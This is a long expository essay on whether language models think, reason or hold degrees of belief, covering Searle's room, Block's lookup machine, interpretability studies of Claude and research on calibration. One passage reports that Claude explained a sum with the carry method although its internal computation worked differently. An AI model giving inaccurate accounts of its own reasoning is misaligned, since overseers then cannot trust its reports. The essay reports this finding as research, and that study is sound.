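Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues concede that the many first-person reports of experience in a model's training text plausibly give a complete explanation of how it can produce such reports, and that this explanation does compete with the explanation that the model is conscious. The contrast with reasoning makes sense, because a model needs some way of adding to answer sums it has never seen, whereas to continue "My tooth has been aching since Monday and" convincingly, it only needs to have learned what people with toothache write. In general, an ability to get things right is harder to explain away than a feeling whose only evidence is the model's report of it.

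An argument that models lack a mental state has to establish that some condition is necessary for that state and that models fail to meet it. Bender and her colleagues argued that a language model's text can't be based on any model of the reader's mind, because the training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues answer that a network might learn to represent people's intentions because doing so helps to predict what they write. Reinforcement learning from human ratings is another reason it might, since the reward depends on an estimate of what people prefer. This shows that the conclusion of Bender and her colleagues doesn't follow, but not that networks actually represent intentions.

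The claim about pain has the opposite weakness. Language models clearly have no bodies, but researchers disagree about whether experience requires one, so the claim is only as convincing as the theory that it does.

### What a system was optimised for

Many readers of the article in The Argument answered that further training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He thinks they confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. A monk can use a brain that evolved for reproduction to decide on a life of celibacy. Similarly, training rewarded the network for good predictions, but that doesn't mean it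 solves a maths problem by working out which token tends to follow which.

Alexander admits that this analogy mixes up two levels. Evolution designed a creature that learns, so its counterpart is the AI company that designs the model. The counterpart of next-token prediction is the learning that happens during a person's life. Here he relies on the theory of predictive coding, or predictive processing, in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report next and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Knowing that tigers pounce helps someone facing a tiger predict what she will see and hear next, so a brain that gets better at predicting builds up a model of the world. Alexander adds, as a deliberate oversimplification, that children learn to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the word a teacher will say after "three plus three is". So people predict sense data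 at the level where a language model predicts tokens, and at the other levels both do something else.

Alexander calls the analogy very close but not exact, and the differences matter in several places.

- **The output.** On this theory a brain predicts what it will see and hear, but a person who says "six" isn't giving a probability that she will hear "six". A base model's prediction *is* its output. Some versions of predictive processing narrow the gap by treating movements as ways of making predictions come true, but this is one of the theory's more disputed parts.
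- **The source of correction.** The world corrects a person's predictions, and she can look again or go somewhere else to check. In pretraining, the only thing that corrects the network is what somebody wrote, even if most writers are wrong, as in the example of Australia's capital.
- **The timing.** People go on learning as they act. A network's parameters normally stay fixed once training is over, so although it can use information from earlier in a conversation, an error there doesn't change the network.

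Neuroscientists also disagree about how much of the brain's work predictive processing explains. If the theory were wrong, Alexander could no longer claim that people and models are predictors on the same level. His point about evolution would still show that a system needn't be doing what it was optimised for. The differences in the list affect what a network is likely to learn and how to describe its output, but none of them shows that training on prediction prevents a system from thinking.

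The levels argument can't establish that a model thinks, either. Developers also optimised the statistical text models of the 1990s for prediction, and few people would say those models thought. Alexander says that what goes on inside both people and AI systems looks like "good, normal thinking". For AI systems, that claim needs evidence from inside the network.

### Searle's room and Block's machine

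The critics' best arguments describe a process that produces the same outputs as a thinker but that few people would call thought. The most famous is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Roger Schank's group at Yale had written a program that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program can answer that he didn't, although that isn't stated in the story. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

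Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. The rules tell him which characters to hand out when he receives others, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are handing in stories and questions. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. He means this to cover every program, however sophisticated, since a person could in principle follow any program's rules by hand.

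Searle's argument differs from the one about matrices. He says that a machine can think, because brains are machines. He even says that a digital computer can think, if the term covers anything that can be described as running a program, because people fit that description and they think. But he denies that anything thinks *solely* because it runs the right program. In his view, brains understand because of their biological causal powers, and whether other materials have such powers is an empirical question.

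The most common answer is that the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But something inside a person can do what the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of parts of the brain that solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most people who catch one couldn't solve them. The philosopher David Cole imagines the people outside the room asking in Chinese how tall the speaker is and what he had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't be Searle's, so his failure to understand them doesn't show that nothing does. Searle is right, however, that neither argument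 shows that something does understand. Inferring understanding from the right answers alone assumes what he disputes.

Searle also considers a program that simulates every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker, run by a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes. He denies that this system would understand Chinese either. Anyone who agrees has to hold that something about real nerve cells matters besides the pattern of their activity, and Searle describes it only as their power to produce understanding.

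Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) has a more modest aim, which is to refute the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything that anyone might say in a conversation. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, rather than being clever. He imagines programmers listing every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one of them always responds sensibly. To make the responses convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

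When a user types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the user's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Like a language model, it makes a random draw. It can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and wrote it down. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the brilliant moves in his games are really the grandmasters'.

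The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes quite arbitrarily that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences then has

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

versions, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence just were the capacity to respond sensibly, the machine would be intelligent wherever it existed. An opponent might add that an intelligent system has to produce its answers without such an explosion in size. Block points out that this is a condition on the internal process, so the opponent has conceded that the process matters.

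He allows that a thinker could work differently from people. If Martians talked, wrote and did science like people but turned out to process information very differently, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only the kind of process the table uses. He thinks the table lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps to do with general principles for learning and solving problems, but he admits he can't say much more about it.

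### What kind of computation

If Block is right, no conversation could prove by itself that a chatbot thinks, because a lookup table could produce the same conversation. Calling what the chatbot does "computation" doesn't settle whether it thinks either, since looking up an entry in a table is a computation and, on a widely held view, so is much of what the brain does when someone solves a problem. Searle would say that no computation is enough for thinking on its own, but his Chinese room argument establishes this only if the man's lack of understanding carries over to the whole system. For anyone who isn't convinced that it does, the next question is what kind of computation a language model performs.

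A rough count shows that the model can't be Block's table. LLaMA-3's 15 trillion training tokens are enough for at most 750 billion sentences of 20 words. Even if all were different, they would include only about one in 1,300 of the $10^{15}$ sentences in Block's estimate, and the fraction for whole conversations would be vastly smaller. Nearly every long conversation is new to the model, so it has to do something other than look up what came next.

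There are still many possibilities between a lookup table and a thinker. Block suggested that a machine could save memory by combining a smaller table with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. The program picked out keywords, so if a user typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it might output a question about what else came to mind when she thought of her father. A language model could be a vastly improved version of this hybrid. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes as its null hypothesis that models only memorise and regurgitate patterns from their training text, which would make them similar to Block's machine. It concludes that models' performance has already overturned many traditional criticisms of neural networks, but that rejecting the hypothesis depends on studying how models learn and what happens inside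 them.

There may be more than one kind of thought. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably do it purely by association, without reasoning.

*Representation in large language models* points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. A network that answers 156 might have a method that works for other numbers too, or it might have seen that particular problem in its training text. Looking inside the network could show which, because the computation differs even though the token is the same.

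## What the network works out before a token is drawn

Predicting text well seems to require a model of whatever produced it, which is one reason to expect a network to do more than lookup. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, gives the example of an interview in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. To predict an answer that appears nowhere else, a system has to work out how the professor will take the question and what follows from the physics the professor knows. According to this argument, a system that can do this can reason about physics at least as well as the professor can.

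Predicting a physics professor's answers may require modelling the professor's reasoning, but that doesn't show that training produces a system that does so. Pretraining lowers the average loss over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with physics. Suppose that the professor's reasoning determines one token in 10,000, and that modelling it would cut the loss on that token by 3 bits. The average would fall by only 0.0003 bits. Learning how professors tend to begin their answers might lower the average more, and it requires no physics. The argument therefore gives a hypothesis about what training produces, and testing it requires looking inside a network.

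The objection that modelling a thinker isn't the same as thinking matters less for reasoning than for feelings. Simulating an addition still produces the sum, even though simulating a storm makes nothing wet.

### Tracing an answer through the network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. A network's individual units are hard to interpret because each usually responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a more readable stand-in for part of the network, with 30 million "features", patterns that switch on for things like Texas, or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, they could then draw a graph of which features strengthen or weaken which others on the way to the output.

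The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a guess about Claude. To test it, the researchers strengthened or suppressed the same patterns in Claude itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude continued with "Austin", which it could have memorised from a similar sentence. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside this two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features made Claude name other state capitals.

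For 36 + 59, the graph showed two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other handled only the last digits, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promoted answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them separately. Claude's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds, but it isn't evidence that Claude doesn't add.

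The same last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude has to supply the year, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the network has memorised a table of one-digit sums, which it uses as part of a method that works on many kinds of problem.

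These are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. The stand-in also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. The graph of Claude supplying the opposite of "small" therefore couldn't show a crucial step, which worked by changing where attention went.

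### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then find a rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led Claude to write a different line that ended in "habit". The "rabbit" features also influenced the choice of "like" earlier in the line. Changing the planned word's features affected the ending only when the change was made at the line break.

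In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning point, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green", which doesn't rhyme and makes little sense. The 70% therefore measures how strongly an imposed target steers the line, not how often the network picks one by itself. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the stand-in may have lacked the right features.

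The network outputs one token at a time, but the calculation behind each token can involve words much further on. Even choosing between "a" and "an" requires some estimate of the word that follows. Training also encourages the network to compute things early, because attention lets later tokens use the numbers it computed for earlier ones. When a prediction late in a line is poor, training also adjusts the parameters that produced those earlier numbers. The network can therefore learn to compute something at a line break that only becomes useful several words later.

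### Thoughts the model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, tests intermediate steps more systematically and on newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated which change to the network's internal numbers would make that token more likely, immediately or later in the text, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. The resulting pattern for "spider", for instance, tends to make the model write "spider" at some point, even if the word is irrelevant to the present output. The researchers call the part of the network's activity made up of these patterns the J-space. Typically, about 25 patterns are active at once.

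They then exchanged one pattern for another and left everything else unchanged.

| Prompt | Patterns exchanged | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| A couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night" | fight → light | coming fight | morning light |
| The opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | big, bigger → long, longer (in English) | 大 (big) | 长 (long) |

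Swapping the planned rhyme in the couplet for another also changed the word before it, as in the rabbit poem. Across 50 two-step factual questions, similar swaps made the new answer the most probable in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the network uses the concept of a spider before it has computed the number of legs. If swapping "spider" changed the answer only because its pattern contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

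The researchers also tried one exchange with many questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 exchanges worked, and 101 worked at double strength. The exchanges failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Some failures may come from the method, which can find only concepts with single-token names.

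The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the network's internal numbers, and a good deal of skilled work happens outside it, such as placing line breaks. To keep lines of text to a fixed width, a model has to know how many characters it has used, although it receives only token IDs. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running total as a position along a curve. Different features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as "place cells" in an animal's brain respond to different locations. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone doesn't determine how well open models place line breaks.

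*Verbalizable Representations* repeats the task with Sonnet 4.5 on 11 passages. While the model was continuing a passage at the right width, the J-space contained almost no numbers, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give the first letter of the count, the replacement changed its answer from F to S. The network had the count in every case, but it used the J-space only to report the count or do something further with it.

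A similar test with eight passages concerned the language of the text. For a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero, and Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at decoding ciphers, completing analogies and writing summaries. It could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical and find answers in a text. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

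The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" that one neuroscience theory uses to explain which information people can report and reason with. It takes no position on whether language models feel anything. It doesn't explain what brings a concept into the J-space, and at some points the researchers can't make sense of the top-ranked words. Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

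### How far ahead next-token training reaches

Experiments like these describe particular networks, but Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a general result about what next-token training can achieve. They imagine an inspector, a small program that is given the real opening of a document and the next *k* tokens, which are either the real continuation or text generated by the model. The inspector applies a fixed yes-or-no test, such as whether a calculation is correct. Its advantage is how much more often it flags the model's text than the real text.

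According to the theorem, minimising the ordinary next-token loss is enough to produce a network whose text no such inspector, up to a chosen size and running time, can distinguish from real text with more than a chosen small advantage. Training the network doesn't require knowing what the inspector tests for. The network's size grows only polynomially with *k* and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

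The proof uses the same kind of reweighting as the formula for penalised reinforcement learning. Suppose that an inspector has an advantage of $\alpha$. Multiply the model's probability for each stretch that the inspector flags by $e^{-\alpha}$ and rescale. The result predicts real text better, and with the natural logarithm its loss per token falls by at least

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

A somewhat larger network could include the inspector's test and make this improvement itself. So if training a slightly larger network doesn't lower the loss by that much, no inspector with that advantage exists. For an advantage of 0.1 over 10 tokens, the threshold is 0.00025. A developer who picks the starting size at random from a suitable range has at least a 0.9 probability of needing to try only two sizes.

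The theorem applies to recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas today's chatbots mostly use transformers. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a given size, which ordinary training may not do. Although the network can stay fairly small, the theorem's limit on its running time grows faster than exponentially with *k*.

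Some such computational burden is probably unavoidable. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text beginning "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". An inspector can easily check the answer by multiplying the factors, so a model that always passed would have to factorise large numbers, which most computer scientists believe is infeasible. It would be easy to produce such sentences by picking the primes first and then multiplying them, but a next-token predictor has to start with the product.

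An earlier paper, *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), shows what can happen when training doesn't reach the lowest loss. It begins with the common objection that small errors add up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this objection concerns generation, and that a program that checks the text and backtracks might fix the problem. They are more worried that the network may never learn to predict accurately.

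The test is a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a starting point and only one reaches the goal. The model receives a list of all the connections and has to write the correct path. Working backwards from the goal makes this easy, because only one path leads back. During training, however, the network is given the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one. After the first step, it can look up the single connection that leads onwards. This shortcut gets every later step right, so the training signal does very little to teach the network how to find the first one.

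Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Both a transformer and Mamba, a network of a different design, failed on new puzzles of the kind they had trained on. Training the networks to predict several tokens at once, without showing them the correct earlier ones, solved the problem in some settings.

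This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to networks that have minimised the loss. These networks hadn't. With five paths, guessing the first step gives a loss of $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, while an ideal predictor would have no loss. Planning a rhyme may also be easier to learn than planning a path. A vague idea of the rhyme can improve the prediction of several words, but tracing half of the path back from the goal doesn't help to choose the first step.

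### Shallow statistics and fragile abilities

Critics have also found signs of next-token training in models' errors. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that models do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable. A program that applied the cipher's rule letter by letter would do equally well on both.

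In 2024 the same group tested o1, a model OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable. The reweighting formula suggests why such a difference could survive further training. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and $\beta$ = 0.5, a probability of 0.51 would rise to 0.88, but one of 0.13 only to 0.52. Both GPT-4 and o1 are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the effect of probability is what one would expect if a network had partly learned a rule and partly relied on what text usually looks like.

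Failures of this kind support what Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call the robustness strategy in *Deflating Deflationism*. Someone who really has an ability should keep it when irrelevant details change, so a model that fails on a slightly altered problem probably solved the original in some narrower way. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a well-known example by Tomer Ullman. In a standard test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she believes is inside. GPT-3.5 passed such tests but often failed once Ullman made small changes, such as making the bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn.

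How much a failure should lower confidence in an ability depends on how often a system with that ability would fail. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be able to track beliefs or to only match patterns. If a system that can track beliefs would fail the altered test 20% of the time and a pattern-matcher 80%, one failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 0.5 to 0.2. If the system with the ability would instead fail 60% of the time, the probability would fall only to about 0.43. Defenders of the models mostly argue that a capable system would fail more often than critics assume.

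Linguists distinguish competence from performance because speakers who know the grammar of their language still make slips when tired. One can draw the same distinction for language models. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues examined the errors on Ullman's tests and found that many arose because the models hadn't inferred that someone can see into a transparent bag. When the test stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. Similarly, simple classifiers can often detect from a network's internal numbers whether a statement is true, so a wrong answer needn't mean that the network lacked the information. Without such evidence, though, one could use the distinction to excuse any failure.

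People's reasoning is also sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. Many accept the invalid argument "All roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" because its conclusion is plausible. We don't usually conclude from this that people can't reason. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because people can usually see the mistake once someone explains it and avoid it next time, and a critic can reasonably ask whether a model can do the same.

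Keller and Eisenmann reply that critics wrongly treat cognitive abilities as all or nothing. Ullman concluded that the models probably had no theory of mind, the ability to track what others think, but Keller and Eisenmann point out that this ability varies even among people. They also describe a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do. If the ability comes in degrees, a model can have part of it, and its failures show the limits of what it has.

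This seems right, but success on 40 new stories doesn't show that a model has the whole ability either. Keller and Eisenmann go too far when they say that evidence of generalisation means we are no longer justified in concentrating on failures, because we need failures to find out where the generalisation stops.

### Whether the intermediate steps are reasoning

Some evidence from inside networks suggests that they reason in the permissive sense, which requires only a general procedure. If a network can use the same internal pattern for "China" to produce a capital, a language or a continent, it isn't just completing a memorized sentence.

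Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager could reply that this is still association, since "Dallas" brings up "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" brings up "Austin". Arithmetic with brackets is harder to explain this way. *Verbalizable Representations* gives Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and its J-space shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successive stages of the forward pass. The number 21 leads to 42 only if the next operation is doubling, so the network has to combine each result with the structure of the problem. The steps in the addition of 36 and 59 also show that a network can follow a general procedure that relies on a memorised table, so association in one part of the process doesn't rule out reasoning in the whole.

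Boghossian's account also requires that the network take its premises to support its conclusion, and none of the exchanges tests this. They also don't show that the network believes its premises. A "Texas" pattern can be active while the network reads a novel, a lie or a question, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the network accepts that Dallas is in Texas.

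## Whether the output probabilities are degrees of belief

The output distribution seems to offer a more direct way to find out what a model accepts. Suppose someone types "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or false?" and the network gives "True" a probability of 0.75. One interpretation is that the model is 75% sure that Fincher directed the film. Philosophers call a degree of belief like this a credence, which ranges from 0 (complete confidence that something is false) to 1 (complete confidence that it is true).

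However, the 0.75 is the probability of a token, whereas people have credences in propositions. A proposition is what a sentence claims, however the speaker words it. Suppose we ask who directed the film, and the model answers "Fincher" with probability 0.45, "David Fincher" with 0.40 and "Tarantino" with 0.15. The first two answers make the same claim, so the model names Fincher with probability 0.85, but someone who looked only at the most likely wording would think the model was less than half sure. Even the 0.40 is a product of two token probabilities, perhaps 0.41 for "David" and 0.98 for "Fincher" after it.

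A user can also ask the model how confident it is, and it might write "90%". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) lists this stated confidence separately from the probabilities of tokens and of whole phrases, and the three needn't agree. A model might write "90%" with a probability of 0.3, and "80%" or "95%" the rest of the time.

### Turning token probabilities into a credence

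Keeling and Street look for a "bridge principle", a rule for converting token probabilities into credences. The simplest rule is to ask a yes-or-no question and take the probability of "Yes" as the credence. This leaves out "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", so a better rule adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative answers. But some of the probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the affirmative and negative totals add up to less than 1. The next repair is to divide the affirmative total by the sum of both totals. If the affirmative total is 0.6 and the negative total is 0.2, the credence is 0.75.

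Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose this ratio as the definition of a language model's credence in a proposition $p$:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of every way of assenting to "Is it the case that p?", including whole phrases such as "I couldn't agree more", and $ds(p)$ is the total probability of every way of dissenting.

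Keeling and Street reject the rule because it ignores relevant answers like "probably" and "unsure". Including them would mix two scales, since nobody knows how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave such answers out because people should say they are certain only if their credence is high, and a definition of credence that counted "I'm certain" couldn't be used to check whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence.

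If a model's credence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", it can rest on a very small share of the model's answers. A model that outputs "I don't know" 97% of the time, "Yes" 2% and "No" 1% is assigned a credence of 0.67, the same as a model that outputs "Yes" two times out of three and "No" otherwise.

Another problem is that a model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although the proposition is the same. Hofweber and colleagues use one form of question, which is convenient but arbitrary. The effect of wording depends partly on training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 and found that the chat version's answers depended more on how the question was phrased.

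### Asking, repeating and reading

Keeling and Street defend three claims about credences in language models.

- The semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They can't just mean token probabilities, because they attribute credences about all kinds of subjects and not only about which token comes next. Many also want models to report their confidence honestly, and they recognise that a model could produce sensible numbers merely by imitating a careful person.
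- The metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Degrees of confidence might explain how a model finds its way around a simulated environment using text commands. Statistical patterns in language might explain it too.
- The epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may give the wrong answers.

Researchers measure a model's confidence by asking it for a number, by repeating a question and counting the answers, or by reading the output probabilities. Reading the probabilities requires a bridge principle that links them to degrees of belief, and Keeling and Street doubt that anyone has a good one. They object to asking the model because the program draws the reported number at random, so whether it matches the model's degree of belief is partly luck.

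Repeating the question many times reduces the effect of chance on the estimate. If a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, its credence in that answer would be about 0.95. If it names him 40 times, Quentin Tarantino 25 times and Sofia Coppola 35 times, its credence in Fincher would be about 0.40. But these counts depend on settings that the user controls. If "True" has a probability of 0.75 and "False" 0.25, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises "True" to 0.90. Top-p sampling with p = 0.7 would remove "False" altogether, and the model would answer "True" every time. Changing these settings presumably doesn't make the model certain that the answer is "True".

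When an answer has several wordings, changing the temperature can change which answer is more probable, even though the ranking of the individual tokens stays the same. Suppose "Yes", "yes" and "Sure" each have a probability of 0.2 and "No" has 0.4. At temperature 1, the three affirmative tokens have a combined probability of 0.6. At temperature 0.5, "No" has a probability of about 0.57, because lowering the temperature favours the single most probable token.

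Keeling and Street suggest that one combination of settings, temperature 1 and top-p 1, isn't arbitrary. Developers typically use temperature 1 in training, and a top-p of 1 excludes no tokens, so sampling reproduces the distribution that the network learned. This removes the distortion, but they still see no guarantee that the counts reveal credences. They say nobody has described a mechanism that would make how often a model gives an answer reflect its credence in that answer.

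### Why repeated answers can be informative

Later work on calibration supplies part of such a mechanism. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often answers are right, so that answers with a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Base models tend to be calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are also calibrated on the meaning of freely worded answers.

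In one study, researchers sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1 and had another language model sort them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

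Pretraining doesn't reward this directly, but there's a plausible reason why it happens. Suppose that on some kind of question a model gives its most probable answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the average log loss by about 0.03 bits per answer. If a network can easily learn such an improvement, pretraining should produce it. But the network has to adjust the probabilities of the first token to make this change, so it needs some estimate of which answer it will give before it starts writing.

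Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument fully and weaker versions of the others. The argument implies that calibration can fail when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the network may not be able to predict at the start what answer the reasoning will reach. Calibration did fail with chain of thought in their experiments.

So sampling a base model's answers repeatedly at temperature 1 can give information about how reliable the model is. But the mechanism ties the answers to the text that follows a question, and only indirectly to the truth, as in the example of Australia's capital.

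### How post-training affects calibration

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings tend to make calibration worse even when accuracy improves, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). The reweighting formula for penalised reinforcement learning shows how both can happen. Suppose a calibrated model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 on each of a group of two-answer questions, and cannot tell which of its favourites are wrong. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the favourite earns 0.7 on average and the other answer 0.3. At $\beta$ = 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of the favourite by $e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.2}$, or 7.39, which raises its probability to about 0.95.

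The model's sampled answers are now right 68% of the time, up from 58%. But it gives its most frequent answer 95% of the time, and that answer is still right in only 70% of cases. The model has become more accurate and badly overconfident without learning anything about the subject.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites an observation by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that scoring, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right does better on average than admitting ignorance. The paper also reports that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. That difference looks more like an effect of the conversational format than a stable degree of belief.

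*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier findings that the confidence tuned models state in words is better calibrated than their token probabilities. Asking a tuned model how confident it is may therefore be more reliable than reading its token probabilities.

Good calibration shows that a model's probabilities are a useful guide to whether its answers are right, but it doesn't show that the model has beliefs. A painted sign that gives the chance of rain as 30% is perfectly calibrated in a town where it rains on 30% of days, and a sign has no beliefs. Poor calibration doesn't rule out belief either, since overconfident people have beliefs.

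### Whether a model's states aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues similarly distinguish between having information and believing it. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals passed by, but the snow doesn't know anything about animals. In their view, the standard of correctness for a belief is truth. A person who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that she is, but she does make one by believing it.

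They argue that the inner states of a model that has only been pretrained don't meet this condition, even if they represent the world. The function of these states is to help predict text, and a false representation that helps with prediction fulfills that function. Post-training that rewards truthfulness can give the states a new function. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings, or training text that developers chose because it was true, might do the same.

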